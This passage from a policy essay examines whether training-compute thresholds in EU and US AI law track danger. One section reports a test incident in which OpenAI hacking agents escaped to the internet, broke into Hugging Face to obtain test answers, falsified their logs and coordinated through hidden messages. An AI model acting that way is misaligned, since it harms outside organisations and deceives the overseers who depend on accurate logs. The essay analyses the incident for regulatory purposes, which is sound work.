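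Even the simple formula can be wrong by enough to change whether a model crosses the threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while a detailed calculation that includes the extra operations needed to process longer texts gives 4.06 × 10^25. An increase of that size would also put V4-Pro over the threshold, but V4-Pro handles long texts differently, so the true correction could be larger or smaller.

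The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgment, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true count could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because thresholds operate on a scale of tenfold differences, but the legal duties change at exactly 10^25 operations.

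Outsiders usually don't know how many parameters a closed model has or how much text its developer trained it on, so they base their estimates on reports about the hardware. Analysts reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of around 3 × 10^14 operations per second. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and the chips typically achieve 20 to 60 percent of their peak speed. An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips would therefore estimate between 7.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations, a sixfold range that includes the European threshold. Better information about the duration narrows the range, but for a newer model the number of chips may also be a guess.

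Another approach is to estimate a model's compute from its test scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute is known. Erben's team suggests this as a spot check on what developers report. But V4-Pro scores 7.7 or 37.7 percent on the same exam depending on how long it reasons, so an outsider would need to know how much inference-time compute was used to get the score. The method would also overestimate the compute of an unusually efficient model, making it look as if the developer had underreported.

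Regulators can ask for internal records, but they have few ways to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, without an independent technical check. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

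### What standard rules can fix

Erben and colleagues reply to Hooker that most of the measurement problems she raises call for a common standard, and they are largely right. The Commission has already decided how to treat low-precision arithmetic, discarded samples and teacher models. It could add rules for ensembles and repeated fine-tuning, and require everyone to use the same detailed formula. Some of these rules would be arbitrary, but applying them consistently would at least let developers plan and regulators compare models. Better records and secure meters could reduce the remaining error.

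V4-Pro scores 7.7 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without long reasoning, 37.7 percent with it, and 48.2 percent with tools as well, but even a perfect count of its training operations would be the same in all three cases. Adding inference-time compute to the count would not solve this, because users decide how long to let the model work after the developer releases it. The newest models AISI tested were still improving with budgets above 100 million tokens. Better tools can also make a model more capable months after its release without changing its training count.

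## How far compute tracks danger and not only general ability

Even if regulators could work out exactly how capable a model is from the number of operations used to train it, they would still need to know whether more capable models are more dangerous. This seems likely for some dangers. A model that breaks into a company's network on its own has to read code, plan ahead and recover from mistakes, and general tests measure the same skills. Other dangers depend more on what data the developer used, who has access to the model and what software surrounds it, which the operation count doesn't measure.

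### Few direct measurements

The best evidence would come from giving the same tests of dangerous skills to many models whose training compute is known. Researchers could then see how closely the scores follow compute, and whether knowing a model's compute improves predictions based on its general exam scores. Published studies of this kind are rare. This is a serious gap in the case for compute thresholds, because the laws are about catastrophic harm and most evidence on scaling comes from exam scores.

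Outsiders would find such a study hard to do. They would have to rely on estimates of training compute for most leading models. The models also refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal looks like inability unless the developer provides a version without safeguards. One model can also outscore another just because it worked for longer.

Even a strong correlation between compute and dangerous skills could say little about models near a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test models spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, and find a correlation of 0.9 between the logarithm of compute and the score on a hacking test. Much of that comes from comparing tiny models with huge ones. If the researchers keep only the models between 10^25 and 10^26, the spread in compute shrinks to a fifth, but the scatter around the trend stays the same. With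 r for the old correlation and k for the ratio of the new spread to the old, the new correlation is

r′ = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²) = 0.18 / √0.2224 ≈ 0.38

Compute would explain 81 percent of the variation in the full sample but only about 15 percent among models between the European and American thresholds. A study would therefore need many models close to the threshold, but few developers train models that large.

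### Hacking skill and general ability

Defenders of thresholds can argue that compute should track the gravest dangers better than it tracks everyday harms, because the gravest dangers require high general ability. A very small model can write an insult, but running a long intrusion, or giving the expert-level help with weapons that the state laws describe, takes broad knowledge and sustained reasoning. Those abilities have usually appeared first in models with large training budgets.

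The evidence for this is best in cybersecurity. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, testified to Californian legislators in August 2026 that two years earlier Anthropic's model had scored close to zero on the cybersecurity tests that the company runs before each release (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). In 2025 models began to beat human competitors in hacking contests. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review.

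Guru said that a model gets better at hacking as it gets better at coding. This makes sense, because finding a bug takes the same reading of the code whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Her testimony is decent evidence that general ability, or at least coding ability, leads to dangerous ability. It is much weaker evidence about compute, because she mentioned powerful hardware but gave no operation counts, and developers also improved their methods, data and tools over the same two years. When asked what had changed, John Lindsay of OpenAI said models had become more persistent and could work through longer tasks. Anthropic also announced in December that some of the year's leading Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

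The argument from general ability also works best when one model does the whole job. Guru described attackers who split an attack into small steps, give the simple ones to weaker downloadable models, and return to a frontier model to finish. In a campaign that Anthropic investigated in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work of spying on about 30 organizations. The group gave the model ordinary, publicly available hacking tools.

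How much ability an attacker needs depends on the target. Dr. Gleason, who leads work on cyber and infrastructure resilience at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the same hearing that Chinese models were several months behind the leading American ones but could do a great deal of damage with much lower capability. In July 2026 intruders broke into roughly 30 water systems in Minnesota in one night. The control equipment was directly reachable from the internet, and Guru said the remedies were basics such as firewalls and passwords. She knew of no use of AI in the attacks, but Gleason cited an industry report that the attackers had used frontier models to scout the control systems and write scripts. If two expert witnesses can disagree about whether AI was involved, it will be hard to learn from incidents how harm varies with a model's size.

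In cybersecurity, the argument for compute thresholds is about half right. The most alarming new abilities appeared first in leading general-purpose models. But weaker models can do serious harm to poorly protected targets, and Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable model is only six or seven months behind the leading models in cyber skills.

### A separate threshold for biology

Biological models are a good test of whether compute can identify danger within one field, because Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for them. It required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins or DNA, using more than 10^23 operations. That is a thousandth of the order's general threshold, so its drafters evidently thought that training on biological data was riskier per operation than training on ordinary text.

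The protein model xTrimoPGLM is well above this threshold. Its developers trained its 100 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6 × 10^23 operations. That count does not show whether the model would help anyone make a weapon. That depends on which proteins it learned from, which tasks it does well, and whether the user has a laboratory.

ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, has been studied more closely for risk. A user provides part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests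 and turning the agent into a weapon.

These are the team's subjective judgments, graded from "unlikely" to "likely". Nobody tested whether people with ESM3 got further than people without it. The team also cites Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

The disagreement is partly about how the steps combine. If the steps are independent, the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of success at each step. Making each of four steps 20 percent more likely to succeed then multiplies the total chance by 1.2^4, or about 2.1, even though no single step has changed much. This supports Qureshi's team. But doubling a chance of one in a million gives only two in a million. Software doesn't provide a laboratory or materials, and if those are the main obstacles, the total chance stays low. Researchers would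 need estimates of the actual chances to settle this, and they can't get those from compute.

There is also an apparent mistake in the paper's figures that matters for a compute threshold. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, and says that the training data contained 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives a much lower number:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 = 6.5 × 10^21

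The higher figure probably belongs to the largest model, which has 98 billion parameters and would reach that figure after seeing each token a little over twice. If so, the largest model used about ten times the revoked American threshold for biology, 10^23 operations, and the smallest used well below it. Anybody can download the smallest model, while EvolutionaryScale offers the largest only through an online service with safety filters. The threshold would therefore flag only the model with safeguards. The largest model is probably better at hard tasks, so it isn't obvious which of the two is more dangerous, but an operation count doesn't account for who can use a model or what safeguards it has.

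### Why EU law leaves ESM3 out

Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3's provider should have the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, but conclude that the law does not meaningfully regulate the model. Even the largest version of ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include biological sequences as a type of input and output. However, the model must first count as "general-purpose".

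The EU AI Act's text leaves some room to cover a biological model such as ESM3. One recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, show significant generality. Another mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. But the Commission's guidelines use a narrower test, under which a general-purpose model normally has more than 10^23 training operations and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it would not normally meet this test. The guidelines also list models of physical systems as examples of models outside the law's scope.

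Qureshi and colleagues think the smallest ESM3 model passes the compute part of this test and fails only the language part. If their compute figure belongs to the largest model, the smallest one fails both. Their main conclusion still holds, because lowering the 10^25 threshold would not cover a model that the Commission does not consider general-purpose. A specialized model can therefore be dangerous and still fall outside the rules for general-purpose models, whatever compute threshold regulators choose.

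### Harms that appear in smaller models

Scale also raises some everyday risks in models far below the legal thresholds. Hooker's examples are toxic text and memorized private data. This partly supports using compute, but it gives no reason to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26.

Developers can reduce both harms without training a smaller model, for instance by filtering the training text or removing repeated passages. A regulator worried about leaks of private data would learn more from checking whether a developer had done this than from counting operations.

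The thresholds in the state laws were never meant for these harms, since those laws define catastrophic risk by deaths and damage. This is less true of the EU's threshold, because the EU's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights. Hooker argues more broadly that governments should say which future risks justify their focus on very large models, because otherwise nobody can judge whether a threshold is likely to reduce those risks. This seems right to me, at least for testing a threshold, because a single number can't track danger in general.

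### Equal compute and unequal danger

Safeguards and access can change how dangerous a model is without changing its training compute much. Before the public release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 50 organizations used it in a defensive program called Glasswing. In the first month they found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic released the model publicly as Fable 5 in June 2026, with safeguards, according to Guru. Anthropic had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Separate programs checked incoming requests and passed risky ones to a less capable model, and Anthropic watched for patterns of misuse. Security teams could apply for fuller access after Anthropic verified their identity.

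None of these layers is perfect, and Guru acknowledged that somebody got around one in June. But a public model without any of them would clearly be more dangerous. Downloadable models are the extreme case. Gleason explained that once people have a copy, the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw access, and users can remove the safeguards without much trouble.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, investigated a break-in in 2026, closed American models refused to process the attack data. According to Gleason, the company had to use a downloadable Chinese model instead. So even having a safeguard isn't a simple measure of how much harm a model will do.

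A model's danger also depends on how many people use it. Lindsay said that new weaknesses emerge once millions of people have access, however much testing a company does before release. A failure too rare to appear in a thousand tests can happen every day in a popular product.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The attackers in that break-in were OpenAI's own agents, which are copies of models that use software tools to pursue a task. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills internally in June and July 2026. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. They falsified parts of their activity logs and left one another hidden messages on a message board. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

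Lindsay blamed a combination of three conditions: the agents had found a way to pass information between test runs, one of the models was an unusually persistent research prototype, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. The company found no evidence that the agents had taken its customers' data. It has an interest in presenting the conditions as unusual, but the account is plausible, and it suggests that training compute was a small factor. A model's training compute is the same whether one copy is running or 700, and whether safeguards are on or off.

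The incident led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs, and it found three cases in which Claude had used very basic techniques to enter the systems of real organizations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the model was told it had no connection. In these cases, too, the setup mistake mattered at least as much as the model's skill.

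### Why California's law did not apply

In August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He didn't say which threshold. In her reply, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, listed several, including compute, spending, 50 deaths or injuries, and $1 billion in damage. Other accounts point to the models' unreleased status. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation.

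The wording of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), narrows down the answer. Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No reported harm on that scale |
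| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The last kind is the closest match, since the agents hid messages and falsified logs. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, though Mission Local describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering everything that happens in an evaluation. The exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills, not for deception of the company. It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably answer no, because the agents were after test answers, or yes, because hundreds of them had coordinated an attack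 without being noticed in time.

The law also covers unreleased models, so the lack of a release does not explain the gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Only the transparency report requirement depends on a model's release. However, a model still in training could fall outside the law if it had not yet reached 10^26 operations.

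The compute threshold alone could have excluded the incident from mandatory reporting, because all four kinds of reportable incident involve frontier models, and the law only encourages reports about other models. Neither the hearing nor the press coverage gives an operation count for OpenAI's models, so it is unknown whether they met the threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, so if he is right, its other provisions explain the difference.

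The narrow definition of harm is therefore the best-supported explanation. It rules out three of the four kinds of incident regardless of the operation count, and leaves the fourth to judgment. OpenAI's proposal is consistent with this explanation. Besides covering models in training, it would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, with no minimum number of deaths. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes state recommendations, published in November, that also call for wider incident reporting. Snow's conclusion is not settled, however, because Bauer-Kahan's office still considers it unclear whether companies had to report any of the year's incidents, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

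The break-in is thus weak evidence against the 10^26 threshold, although it strongly suggests that a law can miss dangerous behavior for reasons unrelated to compute. Anthropic's disclosure is more relevant to the threshold. Guru said that one of the models involved in the company's incidents was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the legal threshold should be lower. She may have meant only that the model was not among the company's best. But if it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to report the intrusion even if somebody had died.

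These gaps also make it harder to find out how well compute tracks danger. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. But if developers have to report only the most harmful incidents involving models above 10^26 operations, the state will collect almost no data on whether models below the threshold cause fewer such incidents.

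## The defence of thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of what critics say about compute as a measure of danger. They argue that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that a crude measure can do this if it is quick and cheap to apply. Heim and Koessler made this case in 2024, partly in reply to Hooker. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues made a similar case to a legal audience in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent of each other.

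### Why the operation count is convenient

Heim and Koessler list six useful features of training compute. They call compute's link with capability and risk the most important and perhaps the most controversial. The other five are practical, and they matter because a regulator has to find risky models before examining them.

Before a large training run starts, developers know roughly how many operations it will take, because they have to plan the use of tens of thousands of chips. Some duties have to apply before anyone can test the finished model. Security rules are one example, because somebody could steal the model's parameters during training. Developers can also use the early estimate to work out whether the law will cover them.

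How early developers know whether a model will cross a threshold depends on which compute the law counts. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later stages usually added little compute when they wrote. The laws also count those later stages. That looks like the better choice now that some developers use far more compute in them, but it makes the total harder to forecast.

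Counting compute also takes far less work than testing for dangerous skills. Pistillo and colleagues point out that tests related to biological weapons need specialists and involve information that is sensitive for national security. A reassuring test result is also hard to trust, because testers who can't get a model to do something dangerous may not have found the right prompt.

Every developer can measure compute in the same unit, the number of operations. Tests of skill go out of date, and there are often several for the same ability, so two companies may report scores that can't be compared. However, the same number of operations doesn't indicate the same level of risk in every field. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biological models should have a compute threshold. Specialized biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough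 to cover them might apply to a very large number of developers.

A low operation count is harder to fake than a low test score. A company could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills without removing the skills, but if it cuts compute without improving its methods, it gets a weaker model. But Pistillo's team mentions other ways around a threshold, such as creative accounting, outsourcing part of the work, or using data centers in a country with looser rules.

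Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. In 2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $70 million, and a company that can afford that can probably afford safety tests too. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and it matters less in the American states, where the revenue threshold already spares smaller companies the heaviest duties.

Finally, outsiders can check the number of operations. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, and an inspector could estimate the count from those bills without seeing the model's design or data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as measurable and concentrated in a few companies. Regulators have made little use of this advantage so far and still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

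Most of these advantages would also apply to the electricity used in a training run. They are good reasons to prefer compute to another measure that tracks danger equally well, but they don't show how well compute tracks danger. Heim and Koessler's own rough ranking of eleven possible metrics rates compute "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and outside verification, but only "medium" for correlation with risk.

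### Compute selects and tests decide

Because compute is a rough guide, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use it to choose which models to examine, then decide what to do next based on tests of those models. A crude measure can justify duties that are light and easy to withdraw, such as notifying the regulator or running tests, but heavier, lasting duties need better evidence about the model itself.

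Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes how a threshold could work as a first filter. A regulator sets the threshold above GPT-4's compute but below what its successor is likely to need. Developers test every model above the threshold for skills such as helping to build a biological weapon, and the regulator restricts only the models that have them. If none do, the regulator raises the threshold and repeats the process with the next generation.

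The essay addresses "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no current model has but a future one might. Its plan works if such abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, since the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. The assumption is less safe now that Anthropic has announced, in December 2026, that some of its leading models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

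Regulators in other fields also sort in two steps. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. These examples show that a simple first filter is normal practice. They give less support to using compute as the measure, because the concentration of a contaminant and the size of an audience are much closer to the harm in question than the number of operations used to train a model.

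*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards, while a risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The table combines the roles the paper gives each kind of threshold with Heim and Koessler's ratings of the underlying metrics.

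| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits or measures | Operations used in training | What the model can do in tests | Probability and severity of harm |
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Low |
| Available before training | Yes | No | Yes, as an estimate |
| Proposed role | Choose models for scrutiny and early precautions | Trigger further safety measures | Help to set capability thresholds and inform decisions |

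Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should not determine whether a developer may go ahead with a risky activity, such as releasing a model. None of the laws in force uses compute this way, since a developer can release a model of any size if it meets its duties. Heim and Koessler would let some precautions, including strong security during training, depend on compute alone, but they think companies should be able to relax these precautions if the model later proves safe enough.

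Risk thresholds are hard to apply directly because AI lacks aviation's long record of failures. Koessler's team therefore suggests using them mainly to set capability thresholds. In an invented example, society accepts at most one extra successful attack of a certain kind in 1,000 years, and five groups each attempt one such attack a year. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.0002, because 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001 extra attacks a year. The capability threshold is the level of skill at which a model would give that much help.

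This is roughly what a reasoned threshold would look like, with a stated harm, an accepted level of risk and reasoning that connects the two. A regulator could in principle then estimate how much training compute produces that level of skill. Heim and Koessler don't attempt this. They say that a threshold of 10^25 should be based on a conclusion that models like GPT-4 need regulating, and one of 10^26 on a belief that no existing model is worrying. These are sensible conditions for choosing a number, but Heim and Koessler don't provide evidence that either is met.

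### How much the two sides share

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They also say most AI rules should not depend on compute. Rules against discrimination in hiring, for example, should depend on how people use a system, and copyright rules should cover general-purpose models of every size.

Hooker would keep compute in her risk index. She also warns that a threshold set too low would select too many models, while one set too high would have no practical effect. Heim and Koessler describe the same two errors.

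In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter. It warns that they could miss small dangerous models and flood evaluators with large harmless ones. The brief cites Hooker for this warning and Heim and Koessler for the recommendation to use thresholds as a first filter, and the two are compatible.

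Heim and Koessler nevertheless accuse Hooker of lacking nuance and describing the existing rules inaccurately. The complaint is partly justified for the American order, which mostly required reports, and for the European threshold, which a provider can challenge. It is less justified for the later state laws, which give officials no way to correct a wrong classification and largely leave the testing stage to the companies. Singer and colleagues describe California as trusting developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

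Pistillo and colleagues end with questions for further research, including how much training compute corresponds to future systems of concern and how anyone could identify the right threshold in advance. Hooker objects that governments set their thresholds without answering these questions. The disagreement is therefore more about what a government may do before the science improves than about the state of the science. What a government may do depends on how much it costs to examine a harmless model and how much harm follows from missing a dangerous one.

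### The cost of being selected

A regulator can accept a threshold that selects many harmless models if selection costs developers very little. The American state laws come fairly close to meeting that condition. AEI describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind the state's approach, notes that companies already produce much of the information such rules would require. Incident reporting also costs a company nothing until an incident occurs.

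The burden is heavier in the EU, where the provider of a selected model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators can adjust these duties to the test results, so that compute alone doesn't determine how much a provider has to do. They also recommend higher thresholds for stricter duties, other things being equal. Yet the EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American order's and carries heavier duties. The two governments may have had different aims, but by that recommendation the European threshold is harder to justify than the American one.

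Selecting a model for scrutiny also creates work for regulators. Hooker points to a severe shortage of technical staff in government, and officials who examine harmless models have less time for more worrying ones. The shortage is a reason for using a filter and for wanting it to be accurate.

Transformer answers critics of the threshold by arguing that the alternative, testing every new model for dangerous skills, would require thousands of evaluations, most of them pointless, and could ruin startups that cannot pay for them. This is a strong argument against testing everything, but a weaker one against Hooker's proposal, because an index with several measures would still be a filter. The choice between the index and the threshold then depends on whether the additional measures improve the selection enough to justify collecting them.

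### The cost of being missed

If a threshold selects a harmless model, good tests can show that it is harmless and the regulator can leave it alone. But the two-stage design does not correct the opposite mistake, because nobody is required to run the tests that would reveal a dangerous model below the threshold.

Transformer accepts that a threshold will miss some dangerous models, arguing that testing every model would catch a few more at an unreasonable price. Whether the price is unreasonable depends on numbers that the essay doesn't give. Suppose that developers release 1,000 models a year, 20 of them above the threshold, and that a thorough evaluation costs $1 million per model. The filter then saves $980 million a year. Testing the other 980 models would be worth the money if it prevented a billion-dollar disaster every year. If it prevented one every twenty years, it would avert about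 $50 million in damage a year, far less than the testing would cost, at least before counting deaths.

Heim and Koessler expect other rules to deal with some of the dangerous models that a threshold misses. Pistillo's team wants thresholds to work alongside incident reporting and monitoring after release, and suggests a lower threshold for downloadable models because a developer can't withdraw them. It also suggests a safety margin for improvements made after the main training run, which it says can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. A margin of that size would lower a threshold of 10^26 to between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25.

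The laws contain only some of these safeguards. The European Commission can correct a miss once somebody notices it. Incident reports could reveal such a miss, but California requires them only for models above the same threshold.

### The benzene case and the burden of proof

Hooker argues that a hard threshold should rest on scientific consensus, and cites a 1980 US Supreme Court decision on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia. The federal workplace safety agency had lowered the permitted concentration in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of cancer at much higher exposures but little at 10 parts per million. The agency reasoned that nobody could identify a safe level of a carcinogen, so it should set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

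The Court struck down the new limit. According to the leading opinion, which lacked a majority, the agency first had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. It was not enough to say that a lower limit might be safer. The comparison supports Hooker's argument, because no government has shown that models trained with 10^25 or 10^26 operations pose a significant risk that smaller ones don't.

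But the leading opinion in the case let the agency rely on a reputable body of scientific thought even if other scientists disagreed, and make cautious assumptions that might overprotect workers. The ruling also interpreted a particular statute limiting what an agency could do, so it doesn't oblige legislatures to meet the same standard when they write a threshold into law.

The opinion also said that the agency could require air monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than the permitted amount of benzene, to check whether the limit was low enough. A compute threshold that only leads to testing and reporting resembles this monitoring more than it resembles the exposure limit, so the case gives some support to the defenders. It also exposes a weakness in the AI laws, because they require most of their monitoring above the threshold, while the monitoring in the opinion checked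 for harm below the limit.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper and colleagues warn more generally that demanding strong evidence before acting can delay protection, as when calls for better evidence helped to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. This makes particular sense for AI, because developers hold much of the information a government would need to justify stricter rules, and may not publish it unless they have to.

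Singer and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma" in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. Governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present the disclosures under California's law as a way out. Heim and Koessler take a similar view of thresholds. They argue that regulators select large models because the models might be dangerous, and should raise the threshold if examination shows that they aren't.

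*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that duties should be in proportion to risk, and advises policymakers to choose a threshold based on what they want the policy to achieve. It also says they should be able to replace the measure itself, not only update the number. For incident reports, it recommends starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it as officials learn more, because broad criteria in other reporting systems have sometimes made important reports hard to find. Widening the set now matters in California, where the narrow definition of harm probably kept the Hugging Face break-in out of the mandatory reports during the past year.

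The argument from delay is convincing for disclosure rules but gives little guidance on where to set a threshold. A government that wants to learn which models are dangerous has a reason to look at models on both sides of any threshold. It could, for instance, require full tests above 10^26 operations and brief reports or occasional spot checks below. That would burden smaller developers somewhat, but it would also produce the evidence the defenders say they want.

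### A lower standard of proof

The defenders are right that a filter needs less proof than a ban. If selection means a few reports and some tests, a government doesn't have to show that every selected model is dangerous, or even that most are. It can reasonably act on the possibility of danger, as long as it keeps the duties light and reviews the threshold.

A government does still have to show that the filter selects a large share of the dangerous models. The share that a two-stage system finds is

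share found = share selected by the threshold × share of those that the tests detect

If the threshold selects 60 percent of dangerous models and the tests detect 90 percent of those, the system finds 54 percent of dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this only to 60 percent. Nobody has measured what share of dangerous models a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations selects, and the efficient Claude models of 2026 give reason to doubt that the share is close to 100 percent at 10^26. A regulator could raise the share by lowering the threshold, but would then have to examine more harmless models, which weakens the claim that the filter is cheap.

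The lower standard of proof also applies only as long as the duties stay light. Illinois, for example, will add a heavier duty, yearly audits, to the definition it shares with California. As a legislature adds duties to an existing threshold, the burden of being selected grows, and evidence that was good enough for a reporting rule may no longer be enough.

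## What would have to be shown for an exact threshold

Compute thresholds can be judged by the same standard statistics as medical screening, where a single number, such as a blood sugar reading, often decides who gets further tests. A false positive is a harmless model that the threshold selects for examination, and a false negative is a dangerous model that it misses. The threshold's sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it selects, and its specificity is the share of harmless models it leaves alone. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so a government has to decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other.

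### Where to put the threshold

A regulator should examine a model if

p × B > C

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, given its training compute. B is the harm that an examination would prevent if the model is dangerous, and C is the examination's combined cost to the developer and the regulator. Dividing by B gives p > C/B. If an examination costs $1 million and would prevent $50 million in harm from a dangerous model, the regulator should examine any model with more than a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If p rises with compute, the threshold should be set at the number of operations where p reaches C/B.

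This p is the probability for models right at the threshold, not the average for all models above it. A few very large models can make that average high even if nearly every model close to the threshold is harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 200 models are dangerous. A regulator is choosing between two compute thresholds, one a tenth of the other.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
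|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 30 | 90 |
| Dangerous models caught | 12 | 18 |
| Dangerous models missed (false negatives) | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless models examined (false positives) | 18 | 72 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 60% |

If an examination counts as a loss of 1 and a missed dangerous model as a loss of M, the total loss is 30 + 8M at the higher threshold and 90 + 2M at the lower one. The lower threshold is better only if M is more than 10. The same result follows from the rule. Of the 60 models between the two thresholds, 6 are dangerous, so p is 10 percent, which exceeds 1/M when M is more than 10.

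For some values of M, neither threshold is the best choice. If M is below 2.5, examining no models is better than using the higher threshold. If M is above 55, examining all 200 is best. These figures assume that an examination always recognizes a dangerous model and prevents the harm. If it prevented only half of the harm, each figure would double.

The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 2 of the 200 were dangerous, and both thresholds kept the same sensitivity and specificity, M would have to exceed 100 for the lower threshold to be worth its extra examinations.

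Forecasts exist for how many models each threshold would select for examination, but not for how many of those models would be dangerous. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. The European threshold would then select 84 more models than the American one. If 8 of those 84 were dangerous, the lower threshold would be worth using if missing a dangerous model were worse than carrying out about 10 examinations. If only one were dangerous, missing it would have to be worse than carrying out 84 examinations.

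### What data cannot settle

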